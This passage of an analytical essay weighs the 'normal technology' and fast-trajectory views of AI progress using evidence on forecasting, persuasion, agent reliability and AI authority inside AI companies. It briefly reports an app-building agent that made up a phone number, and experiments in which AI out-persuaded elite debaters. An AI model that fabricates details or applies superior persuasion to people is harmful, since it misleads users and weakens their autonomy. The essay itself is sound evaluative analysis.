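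All four begin with AI taking over more of the work, as is happening now, so early data can do little to distinguish them.

Both camps can also explain away results that look bad for them. In 2025, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. The camp that expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while the camp that expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI automates more research tasks, the fast camp sees a process that will speed itself up. The slow camp can reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

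It is risky to wait for decisive evidence. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering, through experiments and new ideas, to strategy. They warn that researchers may have little data about the top of the ladder until shortly before full automation. Companies might also keep their best systems for internal use, so that outsiders see few effects until the change is already large. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and justifies preparing now.

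The participants failed to find a test in 2025, but the two views may still disagree about some of what will happen before 2030. The participants were looking for strong disagreements, and many weak ones can add up. The *AI 2027* group also "only barely" accepted some of the shared forecasts, such as no strong AGI before 2029.

One shared forecast already looks doubtful. The joint statement in Asterisk predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) notes that by August 2026 language models could solve important open problems in mathematics. People can argue about whether a proof counts as new science and whether an AI system works independently when people choose the problem. But an event that surprises both camps can still favour one of them. If the trajectory side gave it a 20% chance and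 the other side 5%, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the trajectory side.

### Indicators since the workshop

Toner and colleagues list 14 indicators of automated AI research and mark those that seem especially valuable or easy to collect. The length of the tasks AI can complete is marked as both, but the two camps already expect it to grow. Two indicators that are harder to collect would distinguish the views better. One is how well AI does "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or involve other people. The other is how well it picks up new facts and skills while working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress on both to depend on slow experience in the real world, while their opponents think AI may make that progress in the laboratory.

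Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues have since developed measures of reliability and begun their open-world evaluations. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they announced plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system. It would show when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in particular fields. They say that crossing these thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. If firms still changed slowly once agents could do a job, that would show the barriers were real, whereas immediate change would show that lack of capability had been the main obstacle.

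On the other side, AI Futures Project has graded the predictions in *AI 2027*. Its early estimate was that events were moving at 65% of the predicted pace, but the newsletter Second Thoughts points out that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Those predictions are compatible with both the trajectory view and the normal-technology view. The two views disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research, and the prediction on that scored 17%, though the group attributes much of the shortfall to having overestimated the starting level.

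AI companies hold some of the most useful indicators, including how much work they delegate to AI and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* builds on CSET's findings and proposes that companies disclose five kinds of information, among them AI's ability to automate particular research tasks, each company's progress towards automation, and any incidents along the way.

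### Can AI beat trained forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions in 2025 that people can check without waiting for strong AGI. One was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. The other was that AI would not outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their self-interest. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do in such areas and that people are already close to the limit.

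Scott Alexander, writing for AI Futures Project, agrees that there must be a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. He argues that in every field, somebody eventually surpasses the person everyone thought was the best possible. In forecasting, for example, the best possible would have seemed to be professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020.

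Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander treats human ability as a biological quantity, while they count the tools people use as part of it. By their definition, better AI can therefore raise human ability too. They also distinguish forecasting from chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage. They think a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as well as the available information allows.

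The reply clears up a misunderstanding about biology, but it could make the prediction impossible to test. If the human team may use the best AI forecaster, the team can copy the AI's answers and never do worse than the AI. The original wording mentions only simple automated tools, so a fair test would compare AI with a trained human team that has only those tools.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now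 beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Cup result does not meet the terms of the prediction. The Cup's questions covered many kinds of events, including whether American states would restrict data centres, and it was not a match against an organised team of superforecasters. With hundreds of entrants, the winner probably needed luck as well as skill. Three AI systems in the top five is stronger evidence than one winner, but how much stronger depends on how many AI systems entered. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

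ForecastBench is a closer comparison, but parity there means that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Parity is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If they are right, AI should catch up with the best people and then stop near the limit. If Alexander is right, AI will keep improving. The results of the next two years should therefore be more informative than those of 2026. If AI is still level with the best human teams at the end of 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about a prediction their critics found implausible.

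The timing already favours the trajectory view somewhat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Speed also matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in their comparison with chess. Telling the Future estimates that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the writer a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

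Profits on prediction markets are weaker evidence. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. But people hear about such returns because they are exceptional. Preseen also did not reach the top five in the September Cup.

AI also still has trouble forecasting what would follow if some other event happened, which matters a great deal to governments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about forecasting events, so it would be wrong if AI pulled ahead on ordinary questions, even if this weakness remained.

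### Can AI out-persuade experts?

The evidence on persuasion is stronger but fits the prediction less well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first two, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

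| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 275 persuaders, some of them twice, and no estimate was higher than the AI's. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

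The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children. The donations were real, though they came out of a £1 bonus.

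These results meet most of the prediction's terms. The people were trained, the AI outperformed them by a meaningful margin, and giving money is an act. But someone who gives part of a small bonus to a children's charity is hardly acting against their own self-interest. The experiments therefore do not refute the prediction, but they weaken the reason for it. If AI can change minds much more effectively than champion debaters, human persuaders were not close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text.

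The AI had no advantage at human speed, but this doesn't help Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because chatbots don't have to type at human speed. They could also argue that the debaters lacked simple tools, such as one that pastes prepared evidence into a message. Nobody has tested whether such tools would close the gap. Researchers can't ethically test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction directly, because that would mean persuading people to do themselves serious harm. The evidence may have to come from fraud instead, for example from whether AI scammers take more money per victim than human ones.

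### What Narayanan told Cotra

In April 2025 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan what would change his mind. She suggested a general-purpose assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights and worked well enough out of the box that he would want to use it. He replied, "That would definitely be a big shift" (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). He listed reliability, cost, missing context and attacks through hidden instructions among the barriers to such an agent. He said he would significantly change his assessment if these barriers all fell within a year or two, even for one application.

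By late 2026 no published test had shown an assistant that reliable, and agents still often failed when they repeated tasks they had already solved. Such an assistant would have been strong evidence for the trajectory view if it had appeared in time. Its absence is weak evidence for the normal-technology view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because *AI 2027* also said that failures at simple errands could last until the end of 2029.

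He also told Cotra it would be "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. The agent that published an iPhone app for about $1,000 came fairly close, but it made up a phone number, so it fell short on reliability, the quality he cared about.

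He also said he would reconsider if a company developed a practical skill mostly in the laboratory, such as driving, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. This would be direct evidence against his claim that AI has to learn such skills through use.

Cotra also asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding that AI systems were quickly gaining authority across the business, leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan called this "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views. Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, which is a step in that direction, but people supervised that work, and it did not involve control over the company's money.

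Cotra also said that slow adoption outside AI development would not reassure her, because she worries that companies will use AI mostly to improve AI and turn to other industries only once they have a far more capable system. Most of the economic effects would then come late and suddenly. Years of modest productivity growth would be almost as likely on her view as on Narayanan's, so they would be only weak evidence for either.

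### Can either view be wrong?

Each side has some reason to complain that the other could fit any result to its view. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". They expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within the rival worldview. AI Futures Project complains that it could not get them to give a probability of transformative AI by any date. It guesses that they mean 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification.

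Mixing forecast and recommendation adds to the problem. If companies gave AI control over important decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that society had ignored good advice, without admitting that their forecast was wrong. To avoid this, they would have to estimate how likely people are to follow the advice.

But they accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they are likely to be entirely wrong. However, the clearest refutation would come too late to help anyone prepare.

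Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion can be proved wrong earlier, but these are not central to the economic argument. Even if AI forecast far better than every team of superforecasters, hospitals and law firms might still take decades to reorganise. That result would instead weaken the claim that AI will not far exceed the abilities of people with good tools, which supports their confidence that people can keep control.

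The objection to the trajectory view is that its supporters can always postpone the date. Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself, and the *AI 2027* team's medians have moved earlier as well as later, but a missed date should still lower confidence in the view. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, so he gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by then. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 2%. If 2030 ends without strong AGI, the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.98, or about 0.5, and someone who had considered the two views equally likely should drop to 34% confidence in Kokotajlo's. He can reasonably choose a later date, but doing so should not restore that confidence.

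Narayanan suggested to Cotra that people should test not only narrow yes-or-no questions but also whole worldviews, using a collection of indicators and some human judgement. This suits a dispute in which few single results are decisive, but each side can interpret the results in its own favour unless both say beforehand what they expect.

### Seven observations to watch

The table lists such expectations. The dates and thresholds in the last column are illustrative, except in two tests that Narayanan accepted, one of a general assistant and one of AI's authority inside companies.

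| Observation | Trajectory view expects | Normal-technology view expects | Late 2026 | Result that would count against a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | It at least doubles and keeps rising as AI takes over the work | Automation grows gradually, and human judgement and outside feedback limit its effects | METR estimates a speed-up of about 2 at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Trajectory: AI does nearly all research tasks by 2029 and the pace hardly changes. Normal: several companies more than double their pace for years with little extra computing power |
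| Paid freelance projects | Success catches up with test scores within a few years | Test scores reach the maximum while much real work stays out of reach | Best agent at 15.8% in July, up from 2.5% in October 2025 | Trajectory: still below 50% in 2029. Normal: near-professional results, including on jobs that involve dealing with clients |
| A general assistant for simple errands | Failures plausibly end by 2030 and probably by 2035 | Failures last much longer | Accuracy has risen, but consistency has improved little | Trajectory: agents still book the wrong flights in 2036. Normal: one works out of the box within a year or two |
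| Authority inside AI companies | AI directs more and more of the research | People keep making the important decisions | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, under supervision | Trajectory: people still direct most research long after AI passes tests of research judgement. Normal: AI leads teams and controls large budgets |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | AI moves clearly ahead of the best human teams | AI levels off near the best human teams | Parity on one test and a win in one mixed tournament | Trajectory: still parity at the end of 2028. Normal: a large, repeated lead over trained teams with simple tools |
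| Persuading people against their own interest | AI becomes much better than trained people | AI does not do meaningfully better | AI beats experts at changing opinions and raising small donations; self-interest untested | Trajectory: AI scams are no more effective per victim than human ones. Normal: they are much more effective |
| AI use and productivity across the economy | Possibly little change until AI automates AI research | A slow rise over decades | Share of US firms using AI up from 18% to 22% in eight months; output per hour up 2.1% in a year | Trajectory: almost nothing, until AI research is automated. Normal: most industries reorganise within a few years |

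How long to wait for these results depends on the cost of acting on the wrong view. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the trajectory view is right. It is worth taking if the probability of that view is greater than C/L. If C is 5% of L, someone who gives the view a 34% chance and someone who gives it 53% should both take the precaution. If C is 40% of L, only the second should. Alexander compares waiting for certainty with early March 2020, when some people thought a severe Covid pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor stress the cost of the opposite mistake, since limits on what companies may release can deprive the public of useful products. Such limits are also harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Low-cost measures avoid much of this conflict, and both camps support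 independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. A government can also prepare a costly measure without using it yet. In July 2026, according to IFP, a policy institute, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Building that capacity would cost far less than an unnecessary slowdown, and a government that waited for proof might not have time to build it.
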